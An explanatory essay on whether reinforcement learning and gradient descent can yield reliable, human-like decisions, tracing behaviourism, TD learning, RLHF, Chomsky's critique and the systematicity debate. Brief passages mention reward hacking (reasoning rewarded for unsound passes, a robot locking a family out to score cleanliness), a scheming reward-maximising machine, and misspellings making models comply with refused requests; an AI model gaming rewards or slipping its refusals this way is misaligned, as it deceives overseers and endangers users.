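# Can reward learning and gradient descent produce reliable, human-like decisions without a theory of the mind?

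## Reward learning, gradient descent and what "a theory of the mind" means

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to increase its total reward, which is a number. The agent tries different actions without being shown the right one, and training makes the actions that bring more reward more likely. Engineers have used RL to build programs that beat the best human players at backgammon and Go. In the 2020s, the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began using RL to turn programs that continue a text into programs that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer.

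People who use the method don't need an account of how deciding works. They specify what counts as success and choose a procedure that adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its decisions succeed. Can decisions made this way be reliable and human-like? Psychologists argued over a closely related question for much of the twentieth century, first about animals and then about people, and much of RL's vocabulary comes from that debate.

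### The law of effect and operant conditioning

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, stated the basic principle of reward learning as the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur. The greater the satisfaction, the stronger the connection. Responses followed by discomfort become less likely to recur.

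The evidence came from cats in "puzzle boxes" with food in view outside. One box opened only after the cat pressed a platform, clawed at a string and pushed a bar. A cat new to the box scratched and bit at everything until something worked. Over repeated trials, the time to escape fell, for example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7, according to the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018).

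Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. Observation can then settle what satisfies a given animal, and the definition doesn't refer to feelings. If "satisfying" only meant "whatever makes a response recur", the law would be circular and therefore empty. Thorndike claimed that this law, together with a law of exercise on which repetition alone strengthens a connection, accounted for all learning, including what other psychologists credited to imitation, ideas or inference. On this view, a cat in a puzzle box automatically comes to "feel like" making a particular response in a particular situation, as the psychologist Eliot Hearst loosely puts it, and doesn't come to expect food.

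B. F. Skinner turned the principle into an experimental programme. He studied what he called operant conditioning, in which an action becomes more or less frequent because of the consequences that followed it. In what is now known as the Skinner box, an animal could press a lever or key for food or water, and the experimenter set the rule for which presses were rewarded. Skinner also saw that training works much better when the trainer first rewards rough approximations of the desired action, a technique he named shaping. He and his colleagues once wanted a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time, but the pigeon never swiped the ball. They then began rewarding it for anything resembling a swipe, perhaps at first just for looking at the ball. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball against the walls.

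Thorndike's law and Skinner's experiments are central to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains behaviour by stimuli, responses and reinforcement. Methodological behaviourism excludes inner states from the science. Skinner's radical behaviourism includes thoughts, but treats them as more behaviour to be explained in the same way. Many psychologists and linguists abandoned both, partly because of Noam Chomsky's critique of Skinner's account of language.

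The law of effect appeared early in computing. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" that would choose at random wherever its instructions left an action open, and record the choice tentatively. It would erase the record if pain followed and make it permanent if pleasure did. Modern RL dates from the late 1980s, when researchers combined this trial-and-error tradition with the mathematics of optimal control and with methods for learning predictions from later predictions. Richard Bellman and others had developed the mathematics of optimal control in the 1950s for steering a system over time.

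The RL that came out of the merger keeps the law of effect but drops the behaviourists' restrictions on what may go on between stimulus and response. Sutton and Barto count learning stimulus-response rules directly from reward as one kind of RL, alongside methods that estimate future reward, build models of the environment or plan ahead. They study idealised learning problems as engineers, asking which methods work, and do not set out to theorise about how people or animals learn. So the success of an RL program is not in itself evidence that behaviourists were right about rats or children, and the failure of behaviourism as a psychology of language does not settle what RL can do.

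### States, rewards and values

At each step of an RL problem, the agent is in some state, meaning the information it has about its situation. It takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions. A policy can be a lookup table but is now usually a neural network, and it often gives a probability for each action instead of a single choice.

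Reward is immediate, and most useful actions bring none, so RL needs the notion of value. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. Julia Haas explains the difference with coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Drinking coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee.

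Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the value of a state is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three readings of γ. The agent may simply value near-term rewards more. Or the task may have a fixed chance of ending at every step (10% if γ is 0.9), so it makes sense to weight a future reward by the probability that the task lasts long enough for the agent to collect it. Or γ may only serve to make learning less noisy. Researchers generally drop the discount when they evaluate a finished agent, which fits this third reading best.

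How does an early step get credit for a reward that comes much later? Thorndike saw the difficulty. He reasoned that a cat would quickly learn to turn a button if the door opened one second afterwards, and would almost certainly never learn if the door took 500 seconds. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the best-known answer, and Sutton and Barto call it the one idea most central and novel to their field. It corrects each prediction by the prediction that comes after it, without waiting for the outcome. Haas borrows an example from the weather: if Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, a TD learner lowers Monday's estimate on Tuesday. The size of the correction depends on the TD error:

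δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent has just moved from state s to state s′ and received reward r. V(s) is its prediction before the move, and r + γV(s′) is a better-informed estimate of the same quantity. The learning rule multiplies δ by the step size and adds the result to V(s).

For example, suppose the agent is making coffee and has whole beans in the first state, ground beans in the second and a full cup in the third. Drinking from the full cup brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else brings any reward. All values start at zero, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity the step size is 1, so each update closes the whole gap.

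| | V(whole beans) | V(ground beans) | V(full cup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first run | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the second run | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After the third run | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first run only the last step produces an error, since 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. On the second run the agent moves from ground beans to a cup that now has a value, and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. On the third run the error occurs one step earlier and is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After that every error is zero and learning stops. With a smaller step size, the agent reaches the same values gradually.

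The backward movement of the error is also the main reason neuroscientists take RL seriously as a description of brains. As Jensen relates, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported in 1997 that the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain follows a similar pattern, tracking the gap between expected and actual value and shifting from the reward to the events that predict it. Later experiments have complicated this account, and some researchers now think dopamine also carries prediction errors about other things, such as movement. Even in its simplest form, the finding concerns only one learning signal, and a brain that uses it could still contain a great deal that no RL textbook describes.

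### With a model and without one

The coffee agent stores only values, so it has no information about what grinding does to beans. This is model-free learning, in which the agent learns the worth of states or actions directly from reward. In model-based learning, the agent also has a world model, which is information it uses to predict the consequences of its possible actions, and it chooses by comparing those predictions.

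Model-based and model-free learners behave differently when the environment changes. Sutton and Barto describe a rat in a maze with two turns to make and four goal boxes. Turning left and then left leads to a reward of 0, left and then right to 4, right and then left to 2, and right and then right to 3. After enough runs, both kinds of learner go left and then right. Someone then puts the rat directly into that box, where it finds a reward of 1 instead of 4. A model-based learner updates the reward in its model, compares the options again and goes right and then right on its next run. A model-free learner has to run the maze, perhaps many times, before the lower reward affects its choice at the first turn.

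Real rats seem to do some of each. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then took the lever away and made some of the rats ill after they had eaten pellets. When the lever came back, no longer delivering food, those rats pressed less from the start, although pressing had never led to illness. Adams later found that the effect almost disappeared after much longer training (500 rewarded presses instead of 100), as if pressing had become a habit. One interpretation of the original result is that the rats consulted something like a model. Not every psychologist accepts this, but Sutton and Barto report that it is widely accepted, and the result is hard to reconcile with Thorndike's claim that animals learn only connections between situation and response.

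### One press of a lever

An agent can also learn by changing its policy directly, without estimating values. Methods that do this are called policy-gradient methods, and they are the most important kind for language models. A single lever press is enough to show how they work.

Suppose a rat facing a lever presses it with probability p = 0.50. Its policy has one parameter, θ, which is the log-odds of pressing, ln(p/(1 − p)). Even odds make θ zero. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) converts θ back to a probability.

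The rat presses and gets a reward of 1. The classic policy-gradient algorithm, which Ronald Williams named REINFORCE, changes θ by the product of three numbers: the step size, the reward, and the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with θ. For a press, that rate is 1 − p, or 0.5 here. With a step size of 1, the log-odds rise by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of pressing becomes 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62. A second rewarded press adds only 0.38 to the log-odds and brings the probability to about 0.71. If the first press had brought a shock scored at −1, the probability would have dropped to 0.38, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5.

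This formula expresses the law of effect, including the claim that greater satisfaction makes a stronger bond. It also works for a network with billions of parameters instead of one, changing each parameter according to how strongly it affects the probability of the action the agent took. The reward determines how far the parameters move, and the network's internal connections determine the direction.

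Two features of the rule matter for almost every later dispute. First, it works only on actions that occur. A rat that never presses never learns to press, which is why Skinner had to start by rewarding the pigeon for so little, and why RL engineers often begin with an easier version of a task. Second, the formula has no term for how the action came about. The update strengthens whatever produced the press, whether that was a reflex or the parts of a long calculation inside the network that favoured pressing. This is where the rule is closest to behaviourism, but the update changes the inside of the agent, which may be as complicated as the network allows.

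### Gradient descent, with reward and without it

The lever rule is one use of gradient descent, a much more general technique that changes parameters by small steps in the direction that most reduces some measure of error. (The lever rule moves towards more reward, which is the same operation with the sign reversed.) For example, suppose a model has a single parameter w that starts at 0 and should equal 1, and the error is (w − 1)². The slope at the start is −2. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 0.2, then to 0.36, and so on towards 1. This is curve-fitting, and it involves no reward or action.

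TD learning is also a kind of curve-fitting. Jensen derives the TD rule by gradient descent on the squared difference between V(s) and a target, r + γV(s′). Each step treats the target as fixed, but the target includes the estimate V(s′), which is still changing, so the agent is fitting a curve to points that move as it learns.

Reward learning therefore differs from the rest of machine learning in its feedback. In supervised learning, every example comes with the correct answer. In RL, the feedback evaluates what the agent did but doesn't specify what it should have done. Sutton and Barto complain that researchers have confused the two since the 1960s, when pioneers of neural networks such as Frank Rosenblatt wrote of rewards and punishments while building systems that learned from labelled examples. Popular accounts still confuse them when they describe all of a chatbot's training as reward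 learning, although most of it isn't.

Training a language model begins with pre-training, in which the model goes through an enormous body of mostly human-written text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it assigns 0.25 to the token that actually comes next, its error is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that can continue almost any kind of text. Nobody has written down a theory of how people think for this process to use, but the text it uses is mostly a product of human thinking.

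Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes later. People compare the model's answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then use its score as the reward when they train the language model by reinforcement learning. They commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because optimizing the score without limit tends to produce answers that score well but that people don't like.

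In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check replaces the reward model. The model attempts a math problem or a programming task, and a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs a set of tests. A pass gets a reward, typically 1, and a failure gets 0. The simplest checks test only the result, so training reinforces any reasoning that ends in a pass, even if it is unsound. In the lever example, the request corresponds to the situation, and the whole answer, including the reasoning, corresponds to the lever press.

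### What "without a theory of the mind" can deny

The phrase has at least three readings, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

In the sense that matters most here, a theory of the mind is something designers might have: an explicit account of how minds represent, reason and choose, which they could use to build or check a system. Much early AI tried to work from something like this. Sutton and Barto recall that from the late 1960s many researchers presumed there were no general principles of intelligence to find, only a vast stock of special-purpose tricks and procedures, and that some spoke of getting a million or a billion facts into a machine. Reinforcement learning (RL) is part of a return to a few general principles. Its designers still decide what the agent can observe, which actions it can take and what earns reward, and Sutton and Barto deny that RL implies a blank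 slate. Deciding what goes into the state already involves a guess about what matters for the decision, so doing without a theory is a matter of degree.

The phrase can also mean that the agent itself has no world model. This can be false even when the designers had no theory of the mind, since the network they trained might still come to contain a model of its surroundings. Haas writes that an RL agent may build a model of its environment but does not need to. Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether it has. Sutton and Barto describe a simple tic-tac-toe program that learns by TD to set multi-move traps for a short-sighted opponent. The program can work out what the board will look like after each of its own possible moves. It uses stored values to get the effect of looking ahead, without a model of the opponent or a search through future sequences of play.

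Mindreading is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Psychologists call it "theory of mind", which is different from the designers' theory of the mind. The tic-tac-toe program also lacks mindreading. It sets traps because certain positions have led to wins against this opponent, without representing the opponent as having overlooked something. An agent that runs mazes could have an excellent world model and no mindreading. Most people are competent mindreaders with no explicit theory of how minds work, which is some reason to doubt that a system needs to contain such a theory to deal with people.

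### What "human-like" and "reliable" can mean

"Human-like" also needs a careful definition. It can mean matching human choices, including mistakes, or matching human competence by any method, and a system can succeed at one while failing at the other. Someone who wants to forecast how drivers will behave on an icy road needs a model that brakes too late when they do. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which combined TD learning with a neural network in the early 1990s, eventually played better than the world's best human players, so it cannot have been choosing all the moves they would choose.

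A system may also have human-like motives. Two carers can do the same things for a patient, one out of concern and the other for the wages, and the difference may show only when nobody is checking. Reward learning makes motives hard to judge because the rewards of people and machines have different origins. As Haas points out, the researcher designs a machine's reward to convey what the machine should achieve. No outside party assigns rewards to an animal. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and something in the animal has to turn it into a reward. How that happens is still in dispute. Two agents with the same learning rule but different rewards could end up caring about entirely different things.

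Reliability is a separate requirement. It means performing correctly every time, across repeated tries, small variations and unfamiliar conditions. Good average performance doesn't guarantee it, because an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 will complete a hundred independent steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

The question is whether designers can use reward and gradient descent, without an explicit account of how minds represent, reason and choose, to build a system that every time decides as people do, or as well as they do, or from similar motives. Researchers have given three kinds of answer. Some hold that reward learning is the wrong foundation, because intelligent behaviour depends on structured thought or understanding that reinforcing behaviour cannot produce. Others hold that reward and scale are enough, a thesis reflected in the title of David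 Silver and colleagues' 2021 paper "Reward is enough". A third group holds that reward learning works only with added structure, either a built-in capacity for modelling the world or a replacement for "behaviourist" reward functions, which evaluate an agent's actions but not its thoughts.

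## The case that reward learning is the wrong foundation

### Chomsky's dilemma

In 1957 B. F. Skinner published *Verbal Behavior*, which tried to explain speech with the concepts he had developed for rats and pigeons. He held that an observer who knew a speaker's surroundings and history of reinforcement could predict what the speaker would say, and that the speaker contributed little else. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959) that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have fairly clear meanings in a Skinner box, but that those meanings cover almost nothing people say outside it. He argued that when the definitions are broadened to cover ordinary talk, the words explain no more than "wants", "likes" and "means" already did.

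On Skinner's account, when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky objects that the viewer might have said "Tilted" or "Clashes with the wallpaper", and Skinner could then have named some other controlling property. Nobody can identify the stimulus until the viewer speaks, so it can't be used to predict what the viewer will say. Chomsky adds that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever having encountered the man or the city.

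Skinner's concept of reinforcement holds up even less well. His examples include a writer reinforced by readers centuries later and an artist reinforced by the effect of the work on other people. In some cases, the speaker only imagines the reinforcing event. Chomsky concludes that "X is reinforced by Y" has come to mean that X wants Y. Thorndike had defined satisfaction independently of its effect on learning, but Skinner defined a reinforcer as whatever strengthens a response. This definition is good enough for comparing feeding schedules, but it makes the claim that reinforcement strengthens behaviour true by definition.

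Chomsky argues that if "reinforcement" keeps its laboratory meaning, the claim that learning requires it is false. Some songbirds learn features of their song before they can sing. Rats learn the layout of a maze without food rewards. Monkeys solve mechanical puzzles left in their cages, and a behaviourist can call this reinforcement only by inventing a drive to solve puzzles. A young child of immigrants may pick up perfect pronunciation from other children in the street, while the parents, who try harder, never do.

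Speakers also produce and understand new sentences, which nobody has ever rewarded them for. Skinner thought of a sentence as key words placed in a grammatical frame. Chomsky compared "friendly young dogs seem harmless" with "furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both have the endings -ly, -s and -less in the same positions, yet only the first is an English sentence. Similarity to familiar sentences doesn't explain how a reader knows this. Chomsky proposed that every speaker has internalised a grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of the language, and that children are somehow specially equipped to construct one from what they hear. He thought it pointless to speculate about how people acquire language before finding out what they acquire, which in effect means that part of a theory of the mind has to come before any theory of learning.

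Chomsky also objected that Skinner was extrapolating from animals, but that objection is now dated. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) cites a count of 369 empirical studies of Skinner's verbal categories between 2004 and 2016, many of them with people. However, more studies can't support a term that fits every outcome, because no result could count against it.

In one respect, the dilemma doesn't apply to RL. The designers of an RL system fix the reward before training starts, so "reward" keeps a definite meaning however complicated the task. The word becomes empty again only when someone explains a person's choice by assuming that the choice must have served some reward.

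Chomsky's point about unrewarded learning has held up well, and language models are the best evidence for it. They learn language in pre-training and are trained with reward later, when they can already produce fluent sentences. A footnote to the review describes a small human counterpart of that later stage. When experimenters said "good" each time a subject produced a plural noun, the subject produced more of them, usually without noticing. Chomsky doubted that this revealed much about normal speech.

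The same models pose a problem for his positive proposal, because nobody gave them a grammar or worked out what they would have to acquire. But they need far more text than a child hears, so children may well start with something the networks lack. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a human learns from roughly 10 to 100 million words and a large model from trillions, and notes that models trained on human-sized amounts are much less impressive.

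### Loosemore's argument about scale

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive psychologist who also worked on AI safety, based a prediction about machines on the failure of behaviourism. In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, an essay from the mid-2010s, he attacks scenarios in which a superintelligent machine schemes to increase its own reward, because he thinks nobody could build such a machine. He accepts that RL works in small parts of a system, where the reward is clear and the sequences of action are short, but denies that it could control a whole intelligent agent.

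One argument against reward learning is that rewards can come too late. A student lives in poverty for years at college before getting a good job. A rat can learn to press a lever by pressing it and getting food, but nobody learns to go to college by trying it several times and noticing that a job follows. A commenter replied that an RL agent can learn to predict future reward, however distant, and act on the prediction. Temporal-difference learning does this, which answers the objection for tasks that an agent can repeat. But it doesn't explain the student's decision, because the student goes to college once and has to work out where a degree leads from what other people have said and done.

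Loosemore also thinks there are too many possible actions to search. A student facing an equation that calls for L'Hôpital's rule, a method for finding certain limits, could instead start singing or drive home. In Loosemore's view, nobody finds the rule by trying things at random until one feels good. The commenter pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in which trained networks rule out most moves immediately, leaving only a few to examine.

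Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, with ten options at each step, only one of them correct, and a reward only for a complete solution. An agent choosing at random will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it never gets a reward to learn from. An agent that already chooses correctly 80% of the time will succeed about once in 87 attempts, which is often enough for training to improve it. Critics of reward learning are right that the number of attempts blind search needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. But engineers avoid most of those attempts by starting from a pre-trained network, or by rewarding partial progress as Skinner did with his bowling pigeon.

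Loosemore's answer to repairs of this kind is the strongest part of the essay. He writes that behaviourists kept adding mechanisms to the simple link between action and reward, until the added mechanisms accounted for all the behaviour and psychologists stopped mentioning the link. He expects AI to go the same way. When another commenter cited Sutton and Barto's definition, which counts any method that solves the RL problem as an RL method, Loosemore said that this was the extra machinery again. If thousands of interacting components have already weighed up a decision, it is unclear why maximising a single number should settle it.

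Reward can build some of the machinery in a neural network, so this argument is wrong to treat the two as alternatives there. Loosemore's rat has a single connection with a strength attached, whereas a policy-gradient update can change billions of connections, including those that weigh up the options. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned which moves to ignore by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, although its designers supplied the rules of Go and a search procedure.

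Language models fit Loosemore's description better, because they learn so much of what they can do in pre-training, before they receive any reward. One commenter suggested a design much like theirs, in which a large unsupervised learner forms a rich description of the world and a crude reward learner uses it to act. Loosemore replied that his essay had already explained why RL wasn't necessary. Later in the thread, the disagreement became much smaller than the essay's title suggests, because he granted that some RL probably occurs at a low level in human brains and insisted only that its properties don't carry over to higher levels.

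His forecasts were more open to challenge. Loosemore estimated that RL would need a PC to control a model helicopter and tens of thousands of processor cores to play Go or Atari games. An artificial rat that could get by in the real world would take more than all the computing power on the planet. Learning to cook a meal would take all the computing power in the local cluster of galaxies, and becoming as clever as Winnie the Pooh would mean turning every molecule in the universe into a computer. He was joking, but he was also making a serious claim that RL's computing needs rise steeply as tasks get harder. The essay contains no measurements to support this claim. It relies on the simplicity of published tasks, such as the hovering helicopters and underpowered cars of a 2008 RL competition.

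The curve was wrong about movement. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues used RL to train a four-legged robot to walk over uneven ground in about twenty minutes of simulation on a single graphics card, and the trained controller then worked on the real robot. In 2023 a racing drone trained by RL at the University of Zurich beat human champions. A rat does much more than move, so these results don't refute the rest of the forecast about rats.

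Cooking is a less clear case. Stanford's Mobile ALOHA robot sautéed shrimp in 2024, but it learned by imitating human demonstrations, without any reward. Language models trained partly by RL hold conversations and write programs that would be well beyond Pooh, and they use a tiny fraction of the world's matter. Loosemore could fairly reply that they started from human text. His forecast about an agent that learns everything from reward, with nothing to imitate, remains largely untested beyond games and movement, mainly because developers have found more efficient ways to start training.

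### Systematicity and the problem of explaining it

Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this property, called systematicity, to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. Connectionism is the view that networks of simple connected units can explain thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection is to the networks themselves, whatever signal trains them, so it applies more broadly than Chomsky's.

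Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas, in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), explain the challenge with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". A symbolic system represents this as a relation with three places, filled by Ann, Bill and Claire. The representation contains these parts, and the system can reorder them. A network could represent the whole sentence by a pattern of activity in which nothing corresponds to Ann or to introducing, and could then fail to represent "Bill introduced Ann to Claire".

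A network might still get every sentence right without explaining systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker who used a list of all four would never make a mistake. But if every speaker has all four sentences and nobody has only three, the list doesn't explain why, because a list of three would have been just as possible. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of that pattern, so *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) reads them as talking about mental representations as well as behaviour. Building a symbolic system out of a network isn't enough either. Brian McLaughlin points out in *Systematicity redux* that connectionism would then explain systematicity only by giving up its claim to be an alternative to symbolic theories.

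In the four-sentence language, a list and a rule produce the same answers and earn the same reward, so reward alone does not favour the rule. If the language were larger, a network might learn the rule more easily than the list, but that would depend on the network and its data.

Symbolic systems have a version of the same problem. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa describes a machine that builds sentences from the words "John", "Mary", "Jane" and "loves". Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reversals. The machine combines meaningful parts into meaningful wholes and still isn't systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that someone could build such a machine, but reply that symbolic systems are systematic "by default", because this one would need an extra rule to block the missing sentences. Their defence is sensible, but it lowers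 the standard from what an architecture guarantees to what it tends to do, which makes it fair to ask what trained networks tend to do.

In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory should require the results it explains, not just accommodate them. They borrow Aizawa's comparison with Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy could accommodate this only by adding an assumption that tied their motions to the Sun's. In Copernicus's system, it follows from their orbits being smaller than the Earth's. Eponon and colleagues regard chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, and RLHF as additions like Ptolemy's, because each may improve the output but the improvement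 doesn't follow from the underlying theory of networks.

This is a more exact version of Loosemore's complaint about extra machinery. RLHF is an odd example, though, because developers introduced it to get answers that people prefer, not to make networks better at recombining what they know. Eponon and colleagues propose ReSynth, which separates reasoning, purpose and memory into independent modules. They derive systematicity by assuming that the reasoning module's operations can always be applied to one another's results. So far ReSynth is a conceptual framework, and they have not shown that a working system could learn such operations.

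### The failures, old and new

Eponon and colleagues cite failures on SCAN, ARC and chained arithmetic as evidence that the problem is architectural. None of these examples accurately reflected what the best systems could do by the time the paper appeared in March 2026.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed SCAN to test whether networks can recombine what they have learned when translating commands into sequences of actions. Early networks that had learned "jump" on its own, and had seen "twice" with other verbs, nearly always failed on "jump twice". In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a language model 14 examples and prompted it to break each command into simpler ones. It scored at least 99% on every version of the test. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting reached only 16%.

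Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. Eponon and colleagues write that large networks have "persistent difficulty" with these puzzles. Language models did badly on them for years, but OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with more computing power. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor.

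The arithmetic result comes from Arian Hosseini and colleagues, who joined pairs of grade-school problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Many models did worse on the pairs than expected from their scores on the separate problems. But the gap was widest in small, cheap and maths-specialised models, and AI systems have since proved theorems with arguments far longer than two steps.

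Eponon and colleagues can reply that the improvements used exactly the repairs they describe. The gains on SCAN needed a special prompting method, and OpenAI had trained o3 by RL to reason at length before answering. That reply would preserve their point about explanation, but it would also mean that the repairs work. If they do, a designer who only wants correct answers may not care whether a theory of networks predicted them, but does have to care if they fail in cases nobody thought to test.

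The most detailed evidence about such failures concerns a network that Lake and Baroni presented in 2023 as meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Using a method called meta-learning for compositionality, they trained this small network by gradient descent, without reward, on a long series of miniature languages. In each language, some made-up words stood for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. The network received examples with their meanings and had to interpret a new combination. Lake and Baroni gave people the same kind of task and reported that their best-performing model was perfectly systematic. On their test, GPT-4, a much larger model without this training, scored 58%.

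Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new test strings from the same miniature grammar and tested that model on each one with every pairing of words and colours. The model was always right on 51 strings, sometimes wrong on 24 and always wrong on 25. On one string, with the examples in a fixed order, it was right 62% of the time when the unfamiliar word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow, although colour should make no difference to a rule about order and repetition.

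Training had included operations that produced between two and eight discs. The model could learn a new word for repeating a number of times within that range, but not a word for repeating nine times or just once. In those cases it couldn't copy the answer even when it was given the answer. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network, leaving out all rules that produced four discs. It learned the lengths on either side of four but did not reliably learn four.

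These results refute the claim of perfect systematicity for that network. They are weaker evidence about people, because nobody gave the new questions to human subjects, although Goodale and Mascarenhas reasonably doubt that people would have trouble with four. The network was also small and had a tiny vocabulary, whereas large language models have had far more varied training.

Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, make the case for the larger models. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, a 2019 model, generates have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shares. Later models have written a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in training. Griffiths and colleagues still report a gap between networks and people. Misspellings, capital letters or a change of tone can make a model comply with a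 dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. But people aren't perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they judge whether an argument is valid partly by whether they believe its conclusion, so a system that always followed the rules wouldn't make human-like decisions either.

### Which premises survive

The critics' predictions of impossibility have held up worst. Value estimates handle delayed reward in tasks that an agent can repeat, trained networks narrow the search, and reinforcement learning controls robots that Loosemore thought it could not control. Chomsky's advice to find out what speakers know before asking how they learn it may still be right for linguists, but engineers achieved fluent speech without following it.

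His argument that reinforcement alone can't explain language still holds, and so does a modest version of the extra-machinery argument. Reward strengthens only actions that occur, so in a long task something other than luck has to make the right behaviour likely enough to be rewarded, whether that is human text, a built-in search or a patient trainer. This counts against treating reward as the only foundation, though it doesn't make reward useless.

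The systematicity argument still holds as a claim about guarantees, because good answers on a test don't establish that a network has learned the rule its designers intended. The network that repeated discs two, three and five times but not four had plainly learned something else. Its designers had no theory from which they could have predicted this, and Goodale and Mascarenhas discovered it by asking the network for four repetitions.

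## The case that reward and scale are enough

### One reward, many abilities

Researchers usually give each part of intelligence its own task, such as labelling photographs for perception or predicting the next word for language. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, then at Google's AI company DeepMind, proposed that a single reward could replace these separate tasks. They hypothesised that all of an agent's abilities serve to increase its reward. In a rich enough environment, earning even a simple reward should require perception, language, social intelligence and generalisation.

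*Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, reproduces the example of a kitchen robot whose only reward is a measure of cleanliness, such as an occasional human inspector's verdict. The robot gets no separate reward for the abilities it needs to keep the kitchen clean. It needs perception to tell clean plates from dirty ones, and memory to know where things go. If it understands people talking about their dinner plans, it can predict how much mess they will make and get more reward. It also benefits from social intelligence, because persuading a child to put down the flour takes less work than cleaning it up. And because it will keep meeting pans, guests and accidents it has never seen before, it has to generalise from those it has.

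Silver and colleagues think reward maximization also explains why an ability exists. An animal needs to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten, and defining perception as object recognition leaves out that reason.

The example describes what a successful robot would have to do, but it doesn't establish that a robot starting from random movements would learn to do it. Sutton drew this distinction himself in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He said the solution also needs a model of the world, and that pursuing reward drives the agent to build one. *Reward is enough* (2021) went further, conjecturing that a sufficiently powerful RL agent would develop general intelligence in practice, though it gave no guarantee of how much experience the agent would need.

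### Circularity and selection

Herbert Roitblat, a psychologist and data scientist, replied in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals, measure the achievement of goals by reward, and then use the maximisation of reward to explain intelligence. Roitblat compares this to the student in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A few months later, Sutton told Hanson that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition", which lends some support to Roitblat's objection.

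But the claim about the kitchen isn't true by definition. A robot could keep the kitchen spotless by locking the family out, and it would then need no language and hardly any social intelligence. Whether a reward requires an ability depends on the environment and the shortcuts available in it, which researchers can investigate. However, defenders of the hypothesis can explain away any failure by calling the environment too simple or the learner too weak. The McGill slides already describe most environments in RL research as "definitely NOT rich enough". Unless someone defines "rich enough" before an experiment, its result can't count against the hypothesis.

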